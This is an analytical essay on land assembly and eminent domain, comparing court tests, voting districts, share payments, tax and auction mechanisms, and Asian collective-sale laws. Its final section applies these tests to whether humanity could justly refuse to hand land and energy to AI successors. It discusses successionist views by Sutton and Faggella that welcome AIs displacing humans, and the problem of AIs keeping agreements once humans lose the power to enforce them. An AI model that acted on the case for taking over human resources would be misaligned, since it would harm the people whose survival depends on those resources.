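A court that looks only at how the public will use the land can also miss an abuse. In *Brinkmann v. Town of Southold* (2024), a family wanted to build a hardware store. The town made a series of demands, tried to buy the site, and then condemned it for a park. A federal appeals court upheld the taking two to one, because a park is a public use and judges do not look into motives. Epstein would either block such a taking or make the town pay for all the family's losses, including the business it could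 not open.

Epstein wants courts to apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to justify its action with more than a conceivable reason. He describes this standard as giving roughly equal weight to two errors, allowing a bad taking and blocking a good one. Judges do not need to find the ideal policy to apply it. He compares the task to setting a minimum driving age, where anyone can see that two is too low even though nobody can prove exactly which age is best.

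Whether closer scrutiny reduces mistakes depends on how accurate the judges are compared with the officials. Suppose officials propose 100 takings, 60 of them worthwhile, and every mistake does equal harm. Judges who approve everything make 40 mistakes. Judges who correctly identify 80% of good takings and 80% of bad ones make 20, because they block 12 good ones and approve 8 bad ones. But if 90 of the proposals are worthwhile, approving everything leads to only 10 mistakes, while judges with 80% accuracy still make 20.

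So judges should concentrate on the kinds of taking that officials are most likely to get wrong. This is a good argument for Merrill's 1986 refinements, even if he no longer finds them in the Constitution. The argument also leaves out that officials may not propose the worst takings if they expect a judge to check their evidence.

A judge sometimes does not need much economics, because she can notice that officials have offered no evidence without being able to estimate the surplus herself. Garnett describes *Daniels v. Area Plan Commission* (2002), in which a federal appeals court stopped a county commission from removing a restriction on land to make way for a shopping centre. The commission had claimed that the centre would help the local economy, but the court found its reasons "conclusory and largely unsupported".

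### Four projects

The tests give the same result more often than the arguments for them suggest. A railway can take a narrow strip of land under all of them, though for different reasons. The railway has few possible routes, the terrain restricts it, and it usually has to carry anyone who buys a ticket.

A landlocked mine is a harder case. If ore has to cross twelve farms to reach the road, any farmer can block it, and the holdout argument applies. If it has to cross only one, Merrill's 1986 test would probably still allow a forced sale, as would Epstein and Bell. But both sides know that the strip of pasture is worth far more to the mining company than to the farmer, so haggling over the price may delay the mine but is unlikely to stop it. Miceli's preference for bargaining seems right here unless delay is very expensive.

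A judge should also find out how the mine became landlocked. The ore's location is natural, but an owner of the mine may have caused the problem by selling the land between it and the road without keeping a right to cross. Such an owner has a weaker claim under Merrill's 1986 test. Claeys would presumably require proof that there was no other way out and give the farmer a share of the mine's gain.

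A shopping centre does badly under most of the tests because it can usually go somewhere else. Even when it can't, the developer may be able to leave out a few plots, as developers did in Seattle. Bell's conditions could still allow a forced sale if the only good site were split among a hundred owners and the centre were clearly worth more than their homes. Judges who defer to legislators would allow it far more easily.

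The Summit carbon pipeline, which caused disputes across the American Midwest in 2025, divides the tests most evenly. Summit Carbon Solutions planned to carry carbon dioxide from ethanol plants in several states to North Dakota and store it underground. Many farmers refused to let the pipeline cross their land. Here is how each test would probably apply to the four projects:

| Test | Railway | Landlocked mine | Shopping centre | Carbon pipeline |
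|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thin market** | Yes | Yes, unless the owner gave up access | Rarely | Where there are few crossings |
| **Holdout from physical conditions** | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly, if the project has real benefits |
| **Strict necessity and a fair share** | Yes, as a common carrier | Only if there is no other way out | No | Easier if it must serve everyone |
| **Better owner and a blocked sale** | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Only if it is worth more than it costs |
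| **Deference to legislators** | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless state law forbids it | Depends on the state |

A pipeline is long and narrow like a railway but can bend more easily, so the market is thin only where Summit has few places to cross. The company also stood to earn a federal tax credit of up to $85 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it stored. If storing a tonne costs $70, the pipeline makes money even if the climate benefit is worth only $50. Summit's willingness to pay farmers well would therefore not show that the project created a surplus, and Epstein and Bell would both need separate evidence that it did.

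Claeys's conclusion depends largely on whether Summit is a common carrier. South Dakota's supreme court ruled in 2024 that the company had not yet proved it was one. If it isn't, Claeys's stricter conditions apply, and the farmers would be entitled to a share of the gain as well as payment for their loss.

South Dakota banned the use of eminent domain for carbon pipelines in March 2025, but that June the governor of neighbouring Iowa vetoed a bill that would have restricted it. Deferring to state governments therefore led to opposite results in the two states, although the farmers' attachment to their land and Summit's need for a route were much the same in both. A more useful law might have let Summit force a sale only where it could show that it had made serious offers along every workable route and still could not secure one.

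## Choosing a form of compulsion: votes, shares and bidding rules

When a project qualifies for compulsion, the law can remove each owner's veto but leave the owners as a group some power to refuse, or a share of the gain. Officials don't have to take the land at market value and hand it to the developer. If the group can refuse, the buyer has to offer enough to persuade owners, who know what the land is worth to them. Kominers and Weyl think this power matters most for private projects, where compulsion without it may do more harm than good.

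Letting a large majority of owners bind the rest is an old idea. Reorganizing farmland in Britain once required the consent of only four-fifths of owners, while in France it required everyone's. Kominers and Weyl cite the historian Philip Hoffman, who argued that this was a large part of why Britain industrialized first, though that seems a large effect to attribute to a voting rule. Company law also lets a majority bind the rest, since a buyer who persuades most of the shareholders can usually force out the others. This causes little hardship because one share in a company is worth about as much as another. But two houses on the same street can be worth very different amounts to the people who live in them, and every scheme for land has to deal with this difference.

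### Letting the neighbours vote

The law professors Michael Heller and Roderick Hills proposed a modern version in *Land Assembly Districts* (2008). An owner, a developer or the city could propose a district for an area whose plots are too small to use well, and planning officials would have to approve it. The district would then negotiate with developers on behalf of all the owners. If a majority voted for an offer, the district would sell the whole area, and the owners would divide the price by a formula fixed in advance, such as each plot's share of the total assessed value. If a majority rejected it, the district would not sell, and the city could not condemn the land instead.

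An owner who voted against the sale could not keep her house if the vote passed. She could take her share of the price, or leave the district and claim ordinary compensation at market value.

Suppose a district has ten owners with equal shares. Eight value their plots at $100,000 each, one at $150,000 and one at $300,000, for a total of $1.25 million. A developer offers $1.5 million, the full value of the site to him, so each owner would get $150,000. Eight owners vote for the sale, the ninth is indifferent, and the tenth votes against it. The sale creates $250,000 of value, although the tenth owner loses $150,000.

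Now suppose the site is worth only 1,100 to the developer and he offers all of it. Each owner would get 110. The same eight vote yes, because each of them gains 10, but the other two lose 40 and 190. This sale destroys 150 of value and passes as easily as the first, because a vote does not measure how much each owner gains or loses.

Even so, the vote is better than an ordinary taking. If market value is 90 a plot, a developer with the power to take the land could profit from any site worth more than 900, whereas the owners in the district would reject any offer below 1,000.

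Requiring more votes would stop the bad sale, but it would also stop some good ones:

| Votes needed | Lowest offer that passes | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 7 or 8 of 10 | 1,000 | Allows harmful sales between 1,000 and 1,250 |
| 9 of 10 | 1,500 | Blocks worthwhile sales between 1,250 and 1,500 |
| 10 of 10 | 3,000 | Blocks worthwhile sales between 1,250 and 3,000 |

Kominers and Weyl explain that the right threshold depends on how many owners value their plots at less than the average. In the example the average is 125 and eight of the ten owners are below it, so a simple majority is too easy to reach. Elsewhere a simple majority can be too strict. If eight owners valued their plots at 150 and two at 50, the eight would vote down an offer of 1,400 for land worth 1,300 to all ten. To choose the threshold, officials would have to know how values vary in a neighbourhood, and they usually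 don't.

The buyer must also have no say in how the owners divide the price. If he could set the shares, he could offer just 650, promise six owners 15.5% each and leave 7% for the other four. The six would get slightly more than 100 each and win the vote. The right to leave at market value limits this tactic, since the other four could each claim 90, but the buyer would still get the land for about 965.

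The buyer could also gain votes by buying plots. Suppose he bought six of the ten plots for 150 each, then used their votes to sell the whole site to himself for 1,000. He would pay the last four owners 100 each, bringing his total to 1,300 instead of 1,500. A district therefore needs a rule against voting on one's own offer. Another problem is that a vote among owners can end tenancies without counting the tenants' losses.

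### Paying owners in shares

*Eminent Domain, Inc* (Lehavi and Licht, 2007) proposes keeping the taking compulsory and changing only the payment. A special company would acquire all the land along with the development project. Each former owner could then choose between market value, measured before the project, and a proportional shareholding in the company.

They were writing soon after New London had settled with the last owners in *Kelo*. Susette Kelo accepted $442,155 for her house, over $319,000 more than its appraised value in 2000. The last six deals cost more than $4.2 million, $2.3 million above the appraised total. One owner who had settled earlier complained that the city had rewarded the others for holding out. If owners held shares, neighbours with similar plots would get similar payments whether they agreed early or late.

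In the ten-owner example, if the land turns out to be worth 1,500, an owner who chose shares has 150 instead of 90 in cash. If the project fails and the land is worth only 700, she has 70 and would have done better to take the cash. The choice protects cautious owners, but if six of them want cash, the company needs 540 before it has built anything.

Shares would be a specific way to meet Claeys's requirement that owners receive a fair part of the gain. They would also make lobbying less profitable for developers, who could no longer count on buying the land at market value and keeping the whole increase. But the owners cannot refuse, so the authority could go ahead with a site worth 1,100, or even 950, and the tenth owner would lose heavily whichever payment she chose. Kominers and Weyl object that Lehavi and Licht use the company only to settle compensation, although the decision to take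 the land cannot sensibly be separated from the price.

### Taxing owners who change the outcome

Economists have designed rules under which owners state how much their land is worth to them, not just whether they want to sell. No such rules can secure every worthwhile sale without forcing some owners to sell or using outside money, so the designers have had to choose whether to lose some worthwhile sales, force some owners to sell, or rely on outside money.

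Under Kominers and Weyl's concordance mechanisms, an individual owner loses most of her right to refuse a sale. Officials first assign each owner a fixed share of any sale price, based for instance on assessed values. The buyer makes an offer for the whole site, and each owner reports what her plot is worth to her. The sale goes ahead if the offer is at least the total of the reports, and each owner then gets her share of the offer, whatever she reported.

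With equal shares, the ten owners would accept 1,500 and reject 1,100, which is the right decision both times. But this works only if they report honestly. The tenth owner would like to claim that her plot is worth 2,000 and block both sales. To discourage this, an owner whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the harm she causes the others. If her share is s and the offer is o, the tax is

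(1 − s) × |o − R|,

where R is the total value of the land as the other owners' reports imply it, scaled up to cover her share.

At the offer of 1,100, the other nine owners would have received 990 for land worth 950 to them. The tenth owner stops the sale, so she pays a tax equal to the 40 they would have gained. (In the formula, s is 0.1 and R is 950/0.9, or about 1,056.) She prefers paying the tax to selling, because she keeps a home worth 300 to her instead of receiving 110.

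Suppose instead that her plot were worth only 130 to her. The honest total would be 1,080 and the sale would go ahead, costing her 20. She could still block it by exaggerating, but she would then pay the same tax of 40, which is more than the 20 she would save. The size of the tax depends on the others' reports, not on hers, so she does best to report honestly.

At the offer of 1,500, she still has to accept 150 for a plot worth 300 to her. Kominers and Weyl promise her only approximate protection. She never gets less than the value of her share of the land as estimated from the other owners' reports, which is about 106 here.

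The 40 also has to go to some outside body, because neighbours who received it would have a reason to provoke her into blocking sales. Kominers and Weyl found a way to refund part of such taxes safely, but it returns nothing when all the shares are equal. In another version, each owner pays the average harm that a report like hers would cause. The owners can then share out all the money, but officials must know in advance how values vary.

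Owners acting together can also defeat the simpler version. The tenth owner could put half her plot in her brother's name, and each of them could report a value of 2,000. Either report alone would block the sale, so neither changes the decision and neither sibling pays tax. The sale at 1,500 would fail and 250 of value would be lost. Kominers and Weyl acknowledge this weakness and consider it especially serious where many sellers can easily split their holdings.

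Their main result is that these rules do at least as well as a buyer making a final offer to a single owner of the whole site. As the number of owners grows, the loss disappears if the owners' values are independent enough, because the buyer can then predict the total. But he can also offer barely more than that total and keep nearly all the surplus. The project goes ahead, the average owner gets little more than her reservation price, and the most attached owners get less than theirs.

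### Guaranteeing every owner her price

Grossman and colleagues make the opposite choice. They require that no owner loses, that no outsider has to contribute money, and that honesty is each participant's best strategy whatever others do. Among the rules that meet these conditions, they look for those that waste the least.

Grossman, Pincus and Shapiro (2010) describe the procedure in *A Second-Best Mechanism for Land Assembly*. Each owner again has a fixed share of the price and reports the least she would accept. Dividing that figure by her share gives the lowest total price she would accept for the site, and the largest of these totals becomes a secret reserve price. Developers then bid for the whole site. If the second-highest bid is at least the reserve, the highest bidder buys the site for the amount of that second bid. Otherwise, the owners keep their land.

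Officials can force the owners to take part but not to sell at a loss. The minimum price an owner reports affects whether the sale happens but not what she receives if it does. Overstating that price gains her nothing and may lose her a sale she would have liked, while understating it may force her to sell for too little.

The reserve depends heavily on the shares. If each of the ten owners has a 10% share, the reserve is 3,000, because the tenth owner needs 300 and would receive that much only at a price of 3,000. The site would then have to sell for more than twice what the land is worth to its owners. If officials gave the tenth owner 24%, the ninth 12% and the others 8% each, the reserve would be 1,250, and everyone would accept any price that at least matched the land's value to its owners. If the shares were instead 20%, 12% and 8.5%, in the same order, the reserve would be 1,500.

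Officials can compare the sizes of plots, but not see that an owner grew up on hers. They can't rely on asking her, because every owner would like a larger share. The owners might end up spending money arguing about shares instead of compensation.

The auction also needs at least two serious bidders. Suppose the reserve price is 1,250, one developer would pay 1,500 for the site and the next would pay 1,200. Even with perfect shares, the site doesn't sell. Selling to the first developer at the reserve price would give the owners a reason to exaggerate, because their reports would then affect what they received.

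Grossman and colleagues prove that no other rules meeting their three conditions do better. This sounds like a stronger recommendation than it is, because people might do better under rules that don't make honesty the best policy. Grossman, Pincus and Shapiro (2016), in *Efficiency and Property Rights in Land Assembly*, report experiments that suggest they sometimes do. Groups of nine participants each owned something worth between 0 and 20 to them, and a computer made offers for the whole set. The table gives the results for three rules based on shares and for a simple form of bargaining, in which the owners named prices and split any surplus equally:

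| Rule | Share of possible gains achieved | Underpayment, as a share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| All nine must be satisfied | 45% | 0% |
| Eight of nine must be satisfied | 15% | 0% |
| Five of nine must be satisfied | 98% | 7% |
| Owners name prices and split the surplus | 80% | 2% |

The figure for eight of nine is lower than the figure for unanimity because of the values the participants happened to draw. In thousands of simulated cases, honest owners achieved 79% of the possible gains under the eight-of-nine rule. With the values drawn in the experiment, they would have achieved only 33%, so the experimental result is little evidence about the rule itself.

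The comparison between five votes and nine is more informative. The unanimous rule is preferable only if a dollar of underpayment matters about eight times as much as a dollar of lost gains. But the offers averaged 180 and the owners' land was worth about 90 in total, so most sales were worthwhile and a rule that approves nearly everything would do well. If the average offer had been 95, the majority rule would have approved many more harmful sales.

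In another version of the unanimous rule, participants could decline to take part, and nobody sold unless all nine joined. They achieved only 8% of the possible gains, although the rule protected anyone who joined and reported honestly. This is a practical reason to make participation compulsory even where the sale is not. The low gains may also reflect people's distrust of rules they find hard to follow. Fewer than half of the reports in the paid rounds were within one point of the truth.

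### Making owners name a price in advance

*Marginal Cost Pricing and Eminent Domain* (Plassmann and Tideman, 2011) starts from the principle that people behave efficiently when they bear the full cost of what they do. One of the two schemes associated with Plassmann and Tideman also taxes owners who change the outcome. Kominers and Weyl consider this scheme more efficient than an ordinary taking but object that it abandons property rights altogether.

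In the other scheme, each owner declares a price for her land, pays tax on that price, and has to sell to anyone who offers it. She pays more tax if she declares a high price, but may lose her home for too little if she declares a low one. If all ten owners in the example declared what their plots were worth to them, a developer could buy the site for 1,250 without negotiating, and the tenth owner would receive her full 300.

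The difficulty is setting the tax rate. Let v be what a plot is worth to its owner, p the price she declares, q the chance that someone buys at that price during the year, and t the tax rate. On average, she gains

q(p − v) − tp.

Suppose an owner has a 5% chance of a sale. Adding $10,000 to her declared price brings her an extra $500 on average. If the tax rate is also 5%, her tax rises by $500, so she has no reason to exaggerate. With a 2% tax she would declare too much, and with an 8% tax she would declare too little and might have to sell at a loss. Officials therefore have to match the tax rate to the chance of a sale, which differs from street to street and rises when people hear rumours of a project. Grossman and colleagues object that setting the rate depends heavily on knowing what the owners believe.

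The scheme also charges owners more if they are more attached to their property. At 5%, the tenth owner would pay $15,000 a year on her declared price of $300,000, while a neighbour who declared $100,000 would pay $5,000. The government could refund some of the tax, but not in proportion to the price she declared, because then she would no longer have a reason to keep that price down. The scheme needs no outside money, but owners pay every year to keep their property and must still sell if someone meets their price.

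*Revelation Mechanisms and Allocative Efficiency* (Plassmann and Tideman, 2019) defends compulsory sale at a self-declared price as the only known mechanism that gives efficient incentives for moving property to those who value it most. *Laboratory Experiments of Land Assembly Without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2022) tested two taxes on self-declared prices, one with a complex formula that made declaring an honest price the best strategy and one with a flat rate. Both increased successful assembly and the gains from trade, but the effects were either statistically insignificant or temporary.

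A milder proposal, which the Mercatus Center calls revealed assessment, would let owners refuse to sell but raise their taxable value to the highest offer they turned down. With a 1% property tax, an owner assessed at $90,000 who refused $150,000 would pay an extra $600 a year. That is a small sum to someone who hopes to gain $50,000 by waiting, and owners who sincerely want to stay would have to pay it too.

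For the ten owners, with equal shares and honest reports, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Least a developer must pay | Tenth owner, if the site is worth 1,500 | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority vote** | 1,000 | Must sell, for a tenth of the price | Her consent, and efficiency |
| **Tax on changing the outcome** | 1,250 | Must sell, for a tenth of the price | Her consent, and usually a balanced budget |
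| **Auction with a guaranteed price** | 3,000 | Keeps her land | Efficiency |
| **Self-declared prices** | 1,250 | Must sell, for 300 | Her right to refuse and freedom from the tax |

Plassmann and Tideman suggest that if people reject all such proposals as too costly, they must think that existing takings cost less. But people may also reject a rule because they don't understand it or don't trust the officials who would run it. A town meeting could follow the vote much more easily than the tax formula, which may be why places that have limited the individual veto mostly rely on percentages.

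### Hong Kong and Singapore

In Hong Kong, the owners of flats in a building each hold a share of the land under it. Since 1999, someone who has bought a large enough majority of these shares has been able to ask the Lands Tribunal to order a sale of the whole property. If the other owners contest the case, the tribunal considers whether the building's age or condition justifies redevelopment and whether the applicant has made reasonable efforts to buy them out. Any sale it orders is by public auction, with a reserve price that reflects the site's redevelopment value. The owners divide the proceeds in proportion to the value of their flats in their existing use.

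The threshold was originally 90%, and a change in 2010 lowered it to 80% for some properties, including buildings at least fifty years old. Further amendments took effect in December 2024. Most buildings under fifty years old still need 90%, while those aged seventy or more need only 65%. Between those ages, the threshold depends on the building's age and whether it is in one of seven districts where the government wants faster redevelopment. The amendments also made it easier to combine adjoining sites and came with more help for minority owners.

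The majority is usually a single developer who has bought out the other owners one by one, rather than a group of owners voting to sell. He is also likely to be the buyer, so he wants a low price. If he owns eight of ten equal flats and bids 1,500, he gets 1,200 back, and each extra dollar he bids costs him only twenty cents. Rivals know this and seldom bid against him. The auction therefore does little to test the price, and the last two owners depend mainly on the tribunal to set a good reserve price. They get part of the redevelopment value, unlike most American owners whose land is taken.

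In Singapore, the residents of a private estate normally agree to sell and then look for a buyer. Under rules introduced in 1999 and tightened in 2007, a collective sale needs the support of owners with 80% of the estate, by both share value and floor area, or 90% if the estate is less than ten years old. Because the residents usually start the sale, most of the owners in the majority are sellers who want a high price, which protects the minority better than if one developer held the majority.

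Objectors can take their case to a specialist board and, if mediation fails, to the High Court. The sale must be in good faith, taking into account the price, how the owners divide it, and any connection between them and the buyer. An owner can also object that she would get less than she paid for her flat, or too little to repay her mortgage. These tests don't measure how attached she is to her home. An owner who paid 80 decades ago and receives 150 counts as having made a profit, even if she would not willingly have left for less than 300.

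Owners sold dozens of estates in this way during the property booms of 2006–07 and 2017–18. The best-known dispute concerned Horizon Towers, which a majority agreed to sell for S$500 million in 2007. Prices then rose quickly, and a few owners fought the sale. Singapore's Court of Appeal stopped it in 2009. The court found that the sale committee had not properly pursued a possible higher offer, and that two members had not disclosed their recent purchases of extra flats. A majority of neighbours can have conflicts of interest, because an owner who borrowed to buy a second flat may care more about selling quickly than about getting a good price.

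### Keeping owners in the project

Owners can also keep land in the area through land readjustment. They pool their plots, give up part of the land for roads and for sale to cover the costs, and get back smaller plots in a better layout. Suppose an owner has 1,000 square metres worth $100 each. She gives up 30%, but the new roads raise the value of the rest to $180 a square metre, so her land is now worth $126,000 instead of $100,000.

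Japan has used this method widely, and a cooperative there can proceed if two-thirds of the owners, holding two-thirds of the land, consent. Kominers and Weyl note that a Japanese system of partial consent sped up development after the war, and that some writers blame the system's later decline for urban sprawl. Lehavi and Licht doubt that such reforms offer a general solution. The method suits fields on the edge of a town, where planners can move boundaries without demolishing much. It is less useful to a developer who wants one building to cover the whole site.

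Claeys's oil field, run by one operator for all its owners, is an example of unitization. Oklahoma can order unitization with the support of owners holding 63% of the field, while Texas has no general law that forces owners to join. Owners have no personal attachment to the oil, so a fixed share can come close to what each would lose, although engineers may disagree about how much oil lies under each plot. An owner who votes against the plan is probably bargaining for a larger share or doubts the engineers' figures.

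## Judging a refusal by humanity to give up resources to AI successors

When a state puts an oil field under one operator, the owners lose nothing they are attached to, and they survive to use the proceeds. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) raise a case in which neither may be true. Suppose AI systems could one day get far more value out of land, energy and matter than humans can. Humans who refused to hand these over might be holding out for a better deal, or they might want to stay where they are, as Edith Macefield did. How to judge their refusal depends a lot on whether they would be giving up a surplus or the things they need to live.

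### The case for better use

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) make the most careful version of the argument in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They discuss computer systems that have conscious experiences and desires and can make their own decisions. A super-beneficiary is a mind that gets far more well-being from the same resources than any human could. The idea goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick's utility monster, which gains more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, seem to have to sacrifice everyone to it.

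In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, giving 120 months of life instead of one. The lives might also be better. Evolution may have made pain stronger than pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them as much. Engineers could perhaps build minds whose pleasures were as intense as our worst pains. If a month of such a life were five times as good as a human month, the same energy would produce 600 times as much well-being.

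Digital minds might think thousands of times faster than humans, but a mind that runs twice as fast needs about twice the hardware, so a unit of energy supports about the same amount of experience at either speed. Speed does let an existing mind keep benefiting from more resources, by living more subjective years in each calendar year, whereas a human with a hundred times as much energy soon runs out of uses for it.

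*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that the original paper confuses one mind outweighing a human with many minds doing so together. This distinction doesn't matter to a utilitarian, who would add up the gains, but it matters to anyone who compares claims one person at a time. Each of the ten minds might have no stronger claim to the energy than the human has, although together they would gain far more.

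It also matters whether the minds exist yet. Someone who thinks morality requires us to improve people's lives, but not to create more happy people, can say that we wrong nobody by never creating the minds. But on a strict version of this view, we also have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Once the minds exist, the reply no longer works. A simple utilitarian would then have to give them everything and let humanity die out, unless humans were still useful. Shulman and Bostrom present this as an implication of the theory but do not recommend it.

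Others welcome the prospect of being replaced by AI. Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error. His *The future of AI* (2026) calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and urges people to embrace it. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he says that our understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans."

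Dan Faggella, who founded an AI research firm, hopes for a "worthy successor", which he defines as an entity with more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and moral value than all of humanity (TechTarget, *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*). Faggella says in John Koetsier's *After AGI with Dan Faggella* that humans experience much more richness than wiggling amino acids did, and that there is presumably just as much more above us. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on the idea.

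Inevitability is a poor reason to give anything up, because if AIs will replace us whatever we do, our refusal blocks nothing and there is no holdout to overcome. Sutton also opposes centralized control of AI and prefers decentralized cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with forcing people to hand over what they own. Faggella's comparison with amino acids is more persuasive, since most of us are glad that evolution did not stop there. But amino acids had no interests to harm, so the comparison supports creating richer minds more than it supports removing people to make room for them.

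An AI could also run an economy well without feeling anything. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* points out that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, which existing AIs lack, though it is unclear whether AIs would need them to be conscious. It also treats being clearly separate individuals as a reason to accept AI successors more readily. A machine that cared only about making paperclips would still study physics, so scientific ability does not prove that an AI has experiences. The better-use argument works only if AIs do have experiences and one mind's gain can make up for another's loss.

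### Rights and loyalty

Someone who believes in rights can accept all of this and still refuse to give up resources. Shulman and Bostrom note that many rights-based theories treat giving away one's own possessions as admirable but optional, and taking other people's as forbidden. A hungry student may benefit more from a sandwich than the banker who bought it, but he still has no right to take it. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton has suggested treating some AIs more like citizens than tools. Citizens can buy land, but they aren't entitled to take a neighbour's house because they would benefit more from it.

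Property rights may protect humans less than this suggests. Suppose a country divides $2 trillion a year equally among 100 million people, so each gets $20,000. If 900 million digital minds then qualify, each payment falls to $2,000. That might be plenty for a digital mind, but it would not feed and house a human, even though nobody has taken anyone's property. Competition from digital workers could also push wages below what humans need to survive. If the digital minds could vote, they could change the property laws too.

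Another reply is that all moral agents are equal, however clever. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) uses this principle to argue that brilliant aliens with a moral society would not experiment on humans. The principle would rule out AIs treating humans as raw material, but it would not settle who gets scarce energy, because the better-use argument requires only that AIs have equal status and gain more from the energy.

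Loyalty to other humans is a different kind of reason for refusing. The philosopher Bernard Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, argues that humans matter to one another, and that there is no cosmic point of view from which they could matter more or less. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we try to rescue them without first asking how intelligent they are.

Williams imagines benevolent aliens who run more peaceful societies than ours and would painlessly remove some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate and others would resist, and he thinks the resisters could appeal to loyalty to their species. If the aliens wanted to eat us, he says, it would be crazy even to debate their rights. He quotes the philosopher Max Stirner, who said that a tiger attacking him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down.

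This is a good defence of people whose lives are at stake, but it works equally well for the tiger, or for an AI that needed our energy to survive. Williams shows why humans may resist without showing why anyone else should take their side.

Critics also doubt that species is a good reason for loyalty. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams against the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who considers species as arbitrary as race. Savulescu says we would hardly care if half the population turned out to be made of silicon. Grau replies that we would still think of them as human, because our everyday idea of a human being does not depend on chemistry. That seems right, but then we might come to think of some AIs as human too. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an AI colleague may be closer to us than a stranger across the world.

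In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) accept that you may save your drowning brother instead of two strangers, but not that you may save one person of your own race instead of two people of another. Even saving your brother might not be justified if you could save two million strangers instead, and the better-use argument is about very large numbers.

They also discuss the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even if we could replace them with something better. For example, we might keep the Great Pyramid even if a finer one could be built in its place. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* imagines an engineered forest with climbable peach and walnut trees and no mosquitoes. The writer would love this forest but would not want it to replace all the others. *Why I am not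 a successionist* similarly prefers that our actual descendants spread over the planets, even if this happens more slowly and with less total well-being. But Cohen accepted that a large enough gain could justify replacing something we value, and 600 to one may be large enough.

### A very small share

Shulman and Bostrom look for a compromise by comparing three policies: giving all resources to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A utilitarian would consider the third policy about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might consider it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds could make total resources so much larger.

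Whether 0.01% is enough for humans depends on the size of that total. If AIs increased the resources people can use ten-million-fold, 0.01% would be a thousand times what humans have now. If they only took over what is already on Earth, 0.01% of the land would be an area slightly larger than Northern Ireland for eight billion people. A sensible agreement would therefore guarantee humans enough to live well before dividing the rest by percentages.

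Humans would also have to trust the AIs to keep the agreement after humans had lost the power to enforce it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest building digital minds so that a large majority want to uphold it. They worry that designing minds to consent might be wrong, but argue that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and there may be no natural default. This works only if humans can reliably build minds with the preferences they intend.

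### One seller or eight billion

Shulman and Bostrom's argument is about well-being, and Williams's is about loyalty. Neither work compares humanity to the owners in a land assembly, so applying the land tests here is new.

If a world government bargained with a single AI buyer, the buyer would not need to assemble resources from many owners. The two would be in a bilateral monopoly, and in Miceli and Segerson's model a single seller gains nothing by waiting. Humanity could still drive a hard bargain, but a forced transfer would need a justification other than the holdout problem.

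In practice these resources have billions of owners, but this creates a holdout problem only if the buyer needs every one of them to sell. A solar farm in Nevada works just as well if a farmer in Kent keeps his field, so his refusal deprives the AIs only of what they could have produced there. This would be true even if solar panels and data centers were to cover the entire surface of the earth, which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks will probably happen, according to Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*.

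A few projects really would need everyone's consent, such as collecting so much sunlight in space that it dimmed the light reaching Earth. If each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that they all agreed would be 0.03%. The holdout argument is strongest here, because the project would almost certainly fail even if nobody was greedy, but going ahead with the project could also kill the people who refused.

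### Refusing at any price

Suppose AIs offer humanity 0.01% of a new energy supply in exchange for its resources, and humanity asks for 1%. If humans would accept 0.01%, they are holding out strategically. People who refuse because the transfer would kill them are sincere, and so are people who refuse because they think machines feel nothing. A higher price would not change the second group's minds, but better evidence might.

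The land argument also differs from the better-use argument in measuring gains by the prices people would pay or accept. If a woman would not give up her life for any sum, her reservation price has no limit and there is no assembly surplus, however much an AI would enjoy the resources that keep her alive. The better-use argument counts well-being, so the gain could be enormous. But few defenders of eminent domain would apply that measure to land, because it would let a family take a widower's house if they would be happier there than he is.

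Prices can mislead in the other direction. An AI with no feelings could outbid every farmer for a field because it could earn more from the land. Its bid would show that it was productive, but not that it had any well-being.

### Resources beyond Earth

The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. AIs that could build in space would therefore give up very little by leaving the whole planet to humans, just as the developers in Seattle built around one house. Using Earth might still save them time at first. If it saved twenty years, humans could demand up to what those years were worth to the AIs. An advocate of succession would answer that many minds could have lived in those twenty years.

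Humans also have a weaker case for refusing to give up planets like Jupiter, where nobody lives, because they already have homes on Earth. If they barred AIs from every other planet, they would be like a farmer who claimed the whole county because he got there first. The case for letting AIs use such places is strong if the AIs have well-being and can use them without endangering anyone.

The AIs' need may also be somebody's fault. A company that created a trillion digital minds without enough energy to run them would be like Merrill's factory owner who bought too little land, except that the minds did not choose to be created. In discussing fast reproduction, Shulman and Bostrom suggest making parents post a bond to cover their offspring's needs. They also report the philosopher Nicholas Agar's argument that we have reason not to create beings whose claims would override our own.

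### Paying people who would not survive

AIs could easily compensate someone for surplus energy. If she controls ten times what she needs, they might offer her better medicine and a longer life in return for nine-tenths of it. But if she gives up the last tenth, she dies and can't spend the payment, and leaving the money to her children doesn't help if they die too.

Sutton might answer that her mind could continue without her body. If people could move into computers and survive, some would name a price for their place on Earth. Others would think the copy in the computer was a different person, and a court that forced them to move would be risking their lives on a disputed theory of personal identity.

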